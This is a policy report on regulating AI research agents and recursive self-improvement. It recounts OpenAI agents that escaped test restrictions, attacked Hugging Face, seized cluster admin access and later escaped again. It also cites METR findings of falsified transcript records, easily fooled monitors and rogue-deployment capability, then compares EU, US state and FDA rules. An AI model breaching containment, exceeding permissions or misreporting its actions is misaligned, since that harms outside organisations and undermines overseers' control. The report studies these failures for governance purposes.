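| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | After a second alert, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted testing |
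| 8–13 July | Built a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack |
| 16 July | Turned to OpenAI's own internal systems | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated a third alert, connected it to Hugging Face and disclosed its role |

According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI made the connection when its staff asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

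Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing some warnings and failing to act on others. The June alert is the clearest case of failing to act. Responders linked the activity to the test and knew about the message board, but left the test running. A week later, the leaders handling the next alert didn't know the board existed.

An access threshold could have required staff to stop a run and tell a named manager as soon as an agent reached the internet without permission. OpenAI's team saw this happen in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. The same duty would have applied again on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Staff would only have had to act on something they had already seen, without predicting an attack on another company. Still, the right trigger is easy to choose in hindsight, and staff might have dismissed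 an early case as a harmless glitch.

Better monitoring might also have helped. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is probably a little generous, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the system better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

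A training-compute threshold would have been much less useful. The research model behind most of the activity was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also tested, yet Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to Sol. Models of similar scale can therefore account for very different shares of the activity, though OpenAI may have run more copies of the research model, so the gap doesn't measure how inclined each model was to attack. A licence requirement for public release would not have covered the research model, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

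### Research agents as insiders

In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues warn that AI systems doing research inside AI companies hold "insider-level access" to the most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future AI systems. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had to break in to reach resources that a research agent may have permission to use.

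OpenAI gives a milder example from AI research. During an internal test, one of its models found a significantly better method for training a small language model. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model could reach the internet, and it followed the benchmark's instructions and published the results. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have been harmed.

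METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined this kind of risk before the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't make it highly robust against attempts to find and shut it down.

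A METR researcher working inside Anthropic found that agents had expansive permissions and that some computing jobs ran outside the monitoring. But the models were "comically bad" at key parts of the process, according to Wiblin (2026), in *Landmark new METR report*. The main protection was therefore the agents' lack of skill, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

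The companies had a lot of influence over this first attempt. Any of them could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support or that mattered little to its conclusions. METR did keep the right to publish without their approval. Still, a regulator would want a version that companies couldn't leave without the public being told.

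### Seven kinds of access

"Access" is too broad a word to put in a rule by itself. At least seven kinds matter for self-improvement, and a company could measure and log each one:

| Access to | What an agent could do with it | What a threshold could measure | What a log could record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Run experiments, train models or run more agents | Chip-hours available without approval, added up across agents | Each job, its purpose and who or what started it |
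| Model weights | Copy a model or alter it through training | Permission to read, copy or overwrite an unreleased model | Every copy or change, and how much data moved |
| Training code and data | Affect what the next model learns | Changes that can take effect without human review | Each change, its author and its reviewer |
| Evaluators | Influence what counts as an improvement | Permission to edit the scoring program or see hidden answers | Edits, and attempts to open restricted files |
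| Credentials | Use systems that belong to someone else | How many systems each credential opens, and for how long | Each use, and which agent made it |
| The internet | Fetch information, publish results or reach other organisations | Which sites the agent can reach and how much it can send | Destinations and amounts of data |
| Other agents | Pool discoveries and divide up work | How many agents can exchange messages or share files | Messages, assignments and shared files |

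Combinations of access can be more serious than any one kind alone. An agent that can edit training code but can't start a training run has to wait for someone to use its edit. If it can also start the run and edit the evaluator, it could carry out several steps of the development loop without anyone's help. A regulator could therefore require a simple log for one kind of access and prior approval for certain combinations.

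What an agent can reach in practice is the hardest thing to measure. The written permissions for the agents in the ExploitGym test gave them no internet access and no way to communicate with one another, so a rule based on those permissions would have placed them well below most thresholds. The company also needs to test whether the boundaries hold, and any breach should count as access from the moment someone detects it.

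Agents may tamper with the logs too. METR found that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained false records of what an agent's commands had done, although all the cases it saw were small and easy to notice. It didn't see agents successfully alter the original transcripts. A company should keep its access logs in a system that agents can't write to, and inspectors should compare the logs with separate records, such as electricity use or network traffic.

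Access during training can also have lasting effects. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had reinforced related attempts by agents to probe the systems around them. People were running the training, so this still wasn't self-improvement. But some of what agents did with unauthorised access probably shaped the model that OpenAI later tested.

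### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI first stopped its leading models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then checked each type of work separately before restarting it. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company paused because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework.

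OpenAI said the pause "did not halt all research". Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment (that the models would behave as intended) before going ahead. It set the conditions itself and decided when it had met them, without publishing a score or a test that would settle the question.

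OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. For Astra, the requirement covers any use with tools. Staff are supposed to pause the activity after the most serious kind of alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. In June, the test had continued because nobody had decided to stop it. The new rule reverses that default, which probably matters more than the exact time limit.

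On 20 September, a research model escaped its restrictions again and gained limited internet access. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI's security upgrades after July were insufficient. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that a kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for a second time.

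News reports disagreed about why OpenAI paused training. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connected the pause to separate incidents over the summer, when agents had collected information from US government websites in unexpected ways. TechSpot notes, however, that the company's incident report links the pause to the escape on 20 September. OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing the website incidents, which may explain the confusion. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, and that it expected to need more pauses.

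OpenAI ended its second pause on 1 October, resuming training with internet access barred, but didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as finding no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

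METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their own findings from a pilot review earlier in the year on 22 October. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected to its agents.

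There has been no general halt since. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models on 17 November, after delaying GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety criteria. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models had become more capable and harder to control.

### Can research agents work with less access?

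A research agent that can't run experiments, read code or install software won't be much use. Restrictions also take time and money. OpenAI reported substantial engineering work, "great cost" and delays to its research after it tightened security. Companies are therefore likely to loosen voluntary limits under the same competitive pressure that Anthropic cited when it dropped its pledge to pause.

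Much of this access doesn't have to be permanent, though. An agent trying to speed up a kernel needs the relevant code and a few chips for testing, but not the weights of every unreleased model. A company could give it credentials that cover that job and expire when the job ends. OpenAI has reduced the standing privileges in its research systems, and Anthropic trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

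Anthropic restricts access by time, waiting 14 days before a new model can help improve its successors. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait. Narrow permissions can still allow more than anyone intended. OpenAI discovered that agents with permission to install software had used that permission to reach the internet.

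Requiring approval for each action would give people more control, but they couldn't review every action of a large group of agents. Suppose 1,200 agents each take one action a minute and a person needs 30 seconds to check an action. The company would need 600 people reviewing without a break. If only one action in a thousand needed approval, one person could check them all. The company would have to reserve approval for the actions that matter most, such as copying weights, starting a large training run or using a new credential.

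Software can check the rest. OpenAI ran its automated reviewer on some of the agents' actions from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. Separately, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. That is a lot of computing, but agents can still do most of their work. The reviewer also needs protection from the agents, since the METR researcher inside Anthropic found some monitors very easy to fool.

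A compute budget would limit how long an agent can persist at a task. According to OpenAI, the agents behind most of the incident used extremely large amounts of reasoning, and some pursued riskier strategies the longer they worked. With a budget, an agent would have to stop and ask for more compute, and someone might then notice that its task was impossible. But the hardest research problems can also take a lot of compute, so a low limit would stop useful work too.

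The budget would also have to apply to groups of agents. If each agent could spend $100 on computing, a group of 700 could spend $70,000 without any of them exceeding its limit. Regulators don't yet have the figures to choose a sensible limit. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of how much computing companies allocate to experiments directed by AI, so a first access rule could simply require companies to report it.

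## What EU and US rules now require of AI developers

OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming training after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic decided for itself when it had met its research threshold. Legislators have begun to limit this freedom. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of the largest AI models to assess severe risks and report some of their findings to a public authority. None of these laws sets a threshold for the pace of AI research, so a company that doubled its pace would have to disclose this only if another duty covered it.

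### The EU's systemic-risk category

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of serious, large-scale harm from the most capable models. Regulators can't measure this risk directly, so Article 51 presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception.

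The Commission can also designate a model below the computing threshold as posing systemic risk. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it should consider, including the model's size, training data, number of business users, level of autonomy and access to tools. EU law therefore treats autonomy and access as signs of risk, but it sets no level of either that triggers a duty by itself. The Commission could designate a model trained with half the threshold amount of computing because it works autonomously with powerful tools, but the Commission would first have to know that the model exists.

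The EU rules took effect in August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later, including the power to request information and recall models.

### Self-improvement in the Code of Practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers can comply with the Act in other ways. Signatories must assess every systemic-risk model for four dangers, including loss of control. The Code defines this as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models as possible causes.

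Signatories must also consider factors that might make these dangers more likely, including a model's ability to automate AI research, improve itself or modify the environment it runs in, its access to tools and computing power, and the level of human oversight. These factors cover much the same ground as autonomy, access and modification thresholds, but the Code doesn't set a threshold for any of them.

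Each company sets its own thresholds, which the Code calls risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. A signatory may continue to develop or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. This includes internal use, so the Code could require a company to stop using a research agent it had never released.

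In practice the company still makes the first judgement, much as it does under a voluntary policy. The main difference is that the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, receives the company's unredacted framework. The framework must include the company's forecasts of when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. If a company defined a tier in terms of automated research, the AI Office would see the kind of forecast that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

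The Code also requires a Model Report, which would probably be the regulator's best source of information about an improvement loop. The company must describe how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how it intends to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems, and disclose relevant advances in efficiency. By comparing successive reports, a regulator could see whether AI was doing more of the development work.

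The Code accounts for scaffolds better than a compute threshold does. Companies must test a model with scaffolding and tools similar to those they expect people to use, which should detect gains like those from the Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold. They must also update the Model Report if new tools or more inference compute materially change what the model can do.

### Does EU law cover a model that stays inside the company?

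The Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release. However, the Act places its duties on companies that put a model on the EU market. Recital 97, which explains how to read the Act, exempts a company's own model when the company uses it only for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

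The Act doesn't make clear whether this exemption covers a research agent. The company could argue that AI research is an internal process like accounting. The Commission could reply that the agent's work is essential to the products the company sells, because the agent helped build them. The Commission's argument becomes stronger as the agent does more of the research.

A model kept for internal use is more clearly covered if the company has released another version of it. The Code generally treats all versions of a model together, including the most advanced ones and those with few safeguards. A company therefore couldn't avoid its duties by releasing a restricted version and keeping a more capable one for its researchers.

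### Three US state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU figure. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. A model can qualify before its release. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies.

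Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how the company reviews risks before using a model extensively in-house, and how it would deal with a model that circumvented oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

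Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes a voluntary promise a legal duty only if the promise is in the framework. Anthropic's main safety policy is a separate document, so breaking a promise in it might have no consequence under the law. The penalty is also small, since even the smallest company in the "large" category earns about $1.4 million a day.

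New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, Dean Ball welcomed both laws' coverage of risks from internal use but pointed out that neither provides a way to check whether companies follow their own plans. He compared this to requiring Walmart to publish its income without requiring an audit. People were already arguing online about whether OpenAI had followed its safety policy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and no auditor was responsible for resolving the dispute.

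Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which uses the same thresholds but adds an audit requirement. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, large developers must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audit also covers the developer's internal controls.

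| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

The auditor checks whether a company complies with the law's framework rules, not whether those rules or the company's own thresholds are strict enough. If a framework has no threshold for accelerating research, the auditor could find full compliance at a company whose pace of research had doubled. The auditor may also learn more than the state does, because the state agency and the attorney general receive a redacted report. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gave auditors access to unredacted materials, which would be better than relying on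 a company's invitation, as METR had to.

Illinois also has a requirement similar to a licence. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, which gives the agency a list of developers to watch but no information about how much of their research is done by AI.

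In all three states, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties for most violations. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California lets certain employees sue if a company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. Because little information about internal use is public, these employees may be the most likely to notice a misleading summary. New York has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

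### What counts as losing control

The laws in California and Illinois define loss of control mainly by its consequences. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

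Developers in both states must report a loss of control that causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to undermine their monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to produce it.

The Hugging Face break-in might not meet these conditions. Nobody was hurt, there is no sign of damage near $1 billion, and Greenblatt found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The EU Code has a simpler condition, which requires a signatory to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody is hurt. If the Act covered the models in the test, a European regulator would have had a right to a report that California might not have been able to demand.

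Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* warns that policymakers lack an actionable, shared understanding of "loss of control", even though the term appears in both SB 53 and the Code. The difference between the two matters for recursive self-improvement because people could lose control gradually. If an agent had taken over most research decisions and staff no longer understood it well enough to redirect it, the situation might meet the EU definition without causing any incident covered by California's law.

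### The White House accord

Bills in Congress would go further than the state laws, but the leading companies' commitments at federal level are so far voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in which the companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

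The federal government's older AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary. The National Law Review points out that the framework relies on people being able to observe an AI system and intervene, which becomes harder when that system makes the most important decisions about its successor.

### One research agent under each regime

Imagine a US company that has annual revenue of $2 billion and has signed the Code of Practice. On 1 February 2028, it finishes training a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and starts using it as a research agent. By 1 May, the company finds that it is making progress twice as fast as before. It plans to release the model in the US and the EU on 1 August. The agent hasn't hurt anyone or broken into any systems.

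| Regime | What the company must do | When | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission that the model is above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Within two weeks of knowing that it will be, so probably before February | The Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Report how it has used the model to develop other models | Normally by 1 August | The AI Office, with a public summary if necessary |
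| California | Summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| New York | Account for similar risks | While it is using the model internally | The state's AI oversight office |
| Illinois | Send a summary like California's and hire an auditor | Every three months for the summary, once a year for the audit | The emergency management agency; the public sees a redacted audit report |
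| White House accord | Nothing that a court can enforce | No legal deadline | Whoever the company chooses to tell |

The doubling on 1 May doesn't create a new duty under any of these regimes, unless the company has written one into its own framework. The EU notification comes earlier and concerns only the size of the training run. The states require information about catastrophic risk during the months of internal use, but not about speed. The company's summary might discuss the doubling if its own assessment concluded that faster research made the agent more likely to evade control, but could otherwise leave it out.

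The company would probably have to disclose the most under the EU Code. It would have to explain how the agent contributed to its research, and might have to update its framework or model assessment if the acceleration made its earlier view of the risks unreliable. But the full Model Report wouldn't normally be due until August. In some cases, the AI Office can allow another 15 business days if the company submits a shorter report in the meantime.

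If the company decided never to release the agent, it might argue that the EU duties didn't apply. The state duties on internal use would still apply.

### What a compute trigger misses

The example company is already above every compute threshold, so the thresholds give regulators no further warning. The agent can make improvements without adding to any model's training compute, as with AlphaEvolve's kernel and the Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold. A compute trigger can identify a company large enough to watch, but it may not show when the company's research starts to accelerate.

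Better algorithms also make it easier for other companies to stay below the line. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and the computing needed to reproduce it falls threefold a year, as *From AGI to ASI* estimates for AI performance in general. The time until someone could reproduce it with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would be:

ln(10)/ln(3) ≈ 2.1 years

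If AI research doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the computing needed would fall ninefold a year, and the wait would shorten to about 13 months. Recursive self-improvement would therefore make the threshold outdated sooner. The revenue condition could leave a second gap, because a well-funded new company might have powerful models before it reached $500 million in sales.

Both systems allow for corrections. The Commission can change the EU threshold or designate a model below it. California's Department of Technology must recommend any necessary changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, but the legislature would have to enact them. Annual reviews may be too slow if the computing needed for a given ability is falling by a factor of nine each year.

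### Why legislators still use compute

SB 53 requires California's reviewers to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. Thresholds based on training compute meet all three criteria fairly well.

For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb estimates training compute from the number of weights *N* and the number of tokens *D*, the small pieces of text it learns from:

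training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

A model with 1 trillion weights would pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. (For models that use only a fraction of their weights at a time, *N* counts only those in use.) A developer must choose both numbers before planning the run, so it knows early whether the law will apply. Autonomy is much harder to predict, since a company may not know how much work an agent can lead until its staff have used it for weeks.

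An inspector can also check the claim against physical evidence. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 30,000 chips would take just over three months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A project of this size leaves records of chip purchases and electricity use. To check how much research an AI leads, an inspector would have to rate a large sample of the work.

The high compute threshold also exempts most developers from the law. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the revenue condition further limits which companies face the heaviest duties. A payments company like Klarna could therefore speed up its training without involving a regulator, as long as its models stayed below the compute threshold.

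This is a good reason to use compute to decide which companies a law covers, but a much weaker reason to use it to decide when a covered company must report a change, because the company can speed up development without changing the measured compute.

### When duties begin at release

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that requirements tied to public deployment don't address the risks of automated AI research, because companies use new models internally first. For example, a research agent might work inside a company for six months before its release. If the company moves at twice its normal pace for the last three of those months, it makes about nine months' worth of progress. The company could have trained a successor before the AI Office received the full report on the original model.

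California's transparency reports have the same weakness, because a developer must publish one when it makes a new model available to outsiders. SB 53 doesn't count access given mainly for development or testing. The report might describe the agent accurately but come out after the agent's work had shaped the next model. Withdrawing the agent from sale wouldn't undo that work, and the next model could still carry any flaw the agent had introduced into its training code.

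There are reasonable arguments for not requiring a full report until a model is released. A company may abandon many experimental models, and reporting fully on each one would take time from more useful safety work. A securely contained model also poses little direct risk to outsiders. But OpenAI's research agents attacked another company even though they were never on sale, and a research agent can affect the public later through the models it helps to build.

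The state summaries on internal use avoid this delay in principle, since the company can't postpone them by postponing the release. But if research runs at twice the normal pace, the company makes six months' worth of progress in the three months between reports. The company also chooses what its assessment measures, and in California it can set any reasonable longer interval between reports. The authority might therefore receive every summary on time and still not learn that the company's research had doubled in speed.

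## Approving software that will change: medical devices and the EU's modification rules

A self-improving system soon differs from the version that an authority licensed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a milder form of this problem, because manufacturers keep retraining the AI in their medical devices. The agency therefore lets a manufacturer describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan when applying to sell a device. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes later without applying again.

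Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, in *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get a weak device approved by promising to improve it. The FDA can also set performance requirements for the changes and require the manufacturer to notify people if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. Plans are optional, as FDA staff explained in the webinar *Final Guidance* (FDA, 2025), and a manufacturer can still apply separately for each change.

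### The three parts of a plan

The details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). This guidance isn't binding, and the FDA's August 2025 reissue keeps the same three parts:

1. Description of modifications. The manufacturer lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test. It states how often it expects to make them and whether every device will get the same update.
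2. Modification protocol. The manufacturer explains how it will collect new data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the passing scores in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and leave the device as it was.
3. Impact assessment. The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what happens if it makes all of them.

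One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. Suppose the original detects 90% of them and the plan allows a loss of up to 2 percentage points. The retrained version detects 89.5% in a test. Because a test on a limited number of cases has a margin of error, the manufacturer should compare the 88% limit with the lower end of a 95% confidence interval:

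lower end = *p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the share detected and *n* is the number of emergencies in the test. With 1,000 emergencies, the lower end is 87.6%, so the update fails. With 5,000, it is 88.7%, so the same measured performance passes. (This treats the original's 90% as exact.)

In this example, the manufacturer has to compare each update with the original device. If it compared each update only with the one before, and allowed a loss of 2 percentage points each time, ten updates could reduce detection from 90% to 70% without any update failing. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should compare each update with both the original and the latest version.

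The statute limits drift between products in a similar way. Manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If that older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare its new product with the version from before the changes, unless the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later application.

### What still needs a new application

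The FDA's examples show where a plan stops:

| Device | Change | New application? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Gives fewer false alarms after retraining | No | The plan lists it and it passes the tests |
| Intensive-care alarm | Can now predict instability in advance, which the manufacturer wants to advertise | Yes | The plan doesn't cover this ability |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Runs on two more smartphones with good enough cameras | No | The plan lists it and it passes the tests |
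| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Gives its analysis directly to patients | Yes | Patients face risks that the plan doesn't address |
| Ventilator software | Works better for one group of patients, but the manufacturer had to use a different reference standard | Yes | The plan lists the change, but the manufacturer didn't follow the protocol |

Most changes to the plan also need a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's (2025) summary of the reissued guidance. A manufacturer therefore can't lower the passing score to let a failed update through. In terms of [the ladder of modification](#), a manufacturer can change a device's weights many times while the evaluator stays fixed. Departing from an approved plan generally puts the device in breach of federal law, and the FDA can seize it or go to court to stop its sale.

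The alarm that learns to predict emergencies is the hardest example to apply to general AI. Its manufacturer retrained it for one purpose, and it gained an unplanned ability. The manufacturer must submit a new application before advertising that ability, and doctors are unlikely to rely on a prediction that the device doesn't officially make. Large general-purpose models also often gain unplanned abilities in training, but a company's researchers can use those abilities even if no one advertises them.

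A plan can include automatic updates, even for a device that keeps learning while hospitals use it. The manufacturer has to state which changes the software will make by itself and which need a person. The FDA says it will consider automatic changes but regards them as more complex, so it encourages manufacturers to discuss them early and propose boundaries. In effect, the FDA could approve a closed loop in which nobody reviews individual updates, if it had reviewed the tests and limits beforehand.

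The FDA also says manufacturers might need to address when they would roll back an update, meaning return devices to an earlier version, but it does not require every plan to cover this.

### How manufacturers have used the plans

Fibresolve, an authorised device with a plan, helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Its manufacturer later updated the diagnostic software under the plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the update had to meet the original device's targets for detecting the disease and for correctly ruling it out. The manufacturer also had to show that the update was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. It kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, so the software couldn't score well by recognising patients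 it had already seen.

Fibresolve is a "locked" device, meaning it doesn't keep learning in use. It therefore shows that a plan can work for an occasional, carefully tested update, but it is little evidence that one would work for a system that changes every few hours.

Most AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 didn't have a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 devices, of which 28, or 16.7%, had one. Fifteen of those were in radiology, where a manufacturer can often test an update on stored images. The FDA didn't finalise its guidance until that December, so the share may well have risen since. The figures don't show how many manufacturers later made a change under their plan.

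### Generative AI in medical devices

The FDA is already unsure how well its methods suit generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper to ask how it should regulate medical devices built on such models (FDA, 2026), and it took comments until 19 October. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper isn't policy or even draft guidance.

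Generative AI medical devices can change in more ways than an alarm whose manufacturer retrains it. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the underlying model, prompts, guardrails and orchestration logic (the code that directs the model's steps) among the parts that can change. AI researchers would call much of this the scaffold. The FDA considers it harder to confine such a device to its intended use, which weakens the basis of a change control plan.

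The underlying model often belongs to another company, which may update it after the device is on sale. The National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) identifies this as one of the FDA's difficulties. A manufacturer can't list and test a change in advance if another company decides when to make it.

The FDA is considering an approach modelled on how hospitals assess doctors. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), because testing every input is impractical, a device would undergo broad tests of medical knowledge and safe behaviour, and its manufacturer would then show that it works in realistic conditions. The FDA would expect more evidence for devices that act with greater autonomy or whose mistakes could do more harm.

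This approach suits an agent with many abilities better than a list of approved changes does. But a doctor who qualifies this year will probably have similar skills and habits next year, whereas a company can replace the model inside a device overnight. The FDA would still have to decide which updates require retesting the device.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act also lets developers plan changes in advance, but only for high-risk systems, which include some AI used in medical devices, hiring and policing. The provider, usually the developer, must show that such a system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the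 system's intended purpose.

For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan, except that for many high-risk systems the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no authority has to approve its list of changes first. Most of the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so there is little experience of how strictly regulators will read the exemption.

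A general AI research agent isn't on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so a company could rewrite one every day without making a "substantial modification" as the Act defines it. The separate rules for general-purpose models might still apply.

### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

Those rules leave open when a modified model becomes a new one, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 to address this. Under them, a firm that significantly changes the generality, capabilities or systemic risk of another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model and takes on legal duties for it. The Commission presumes a significant change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

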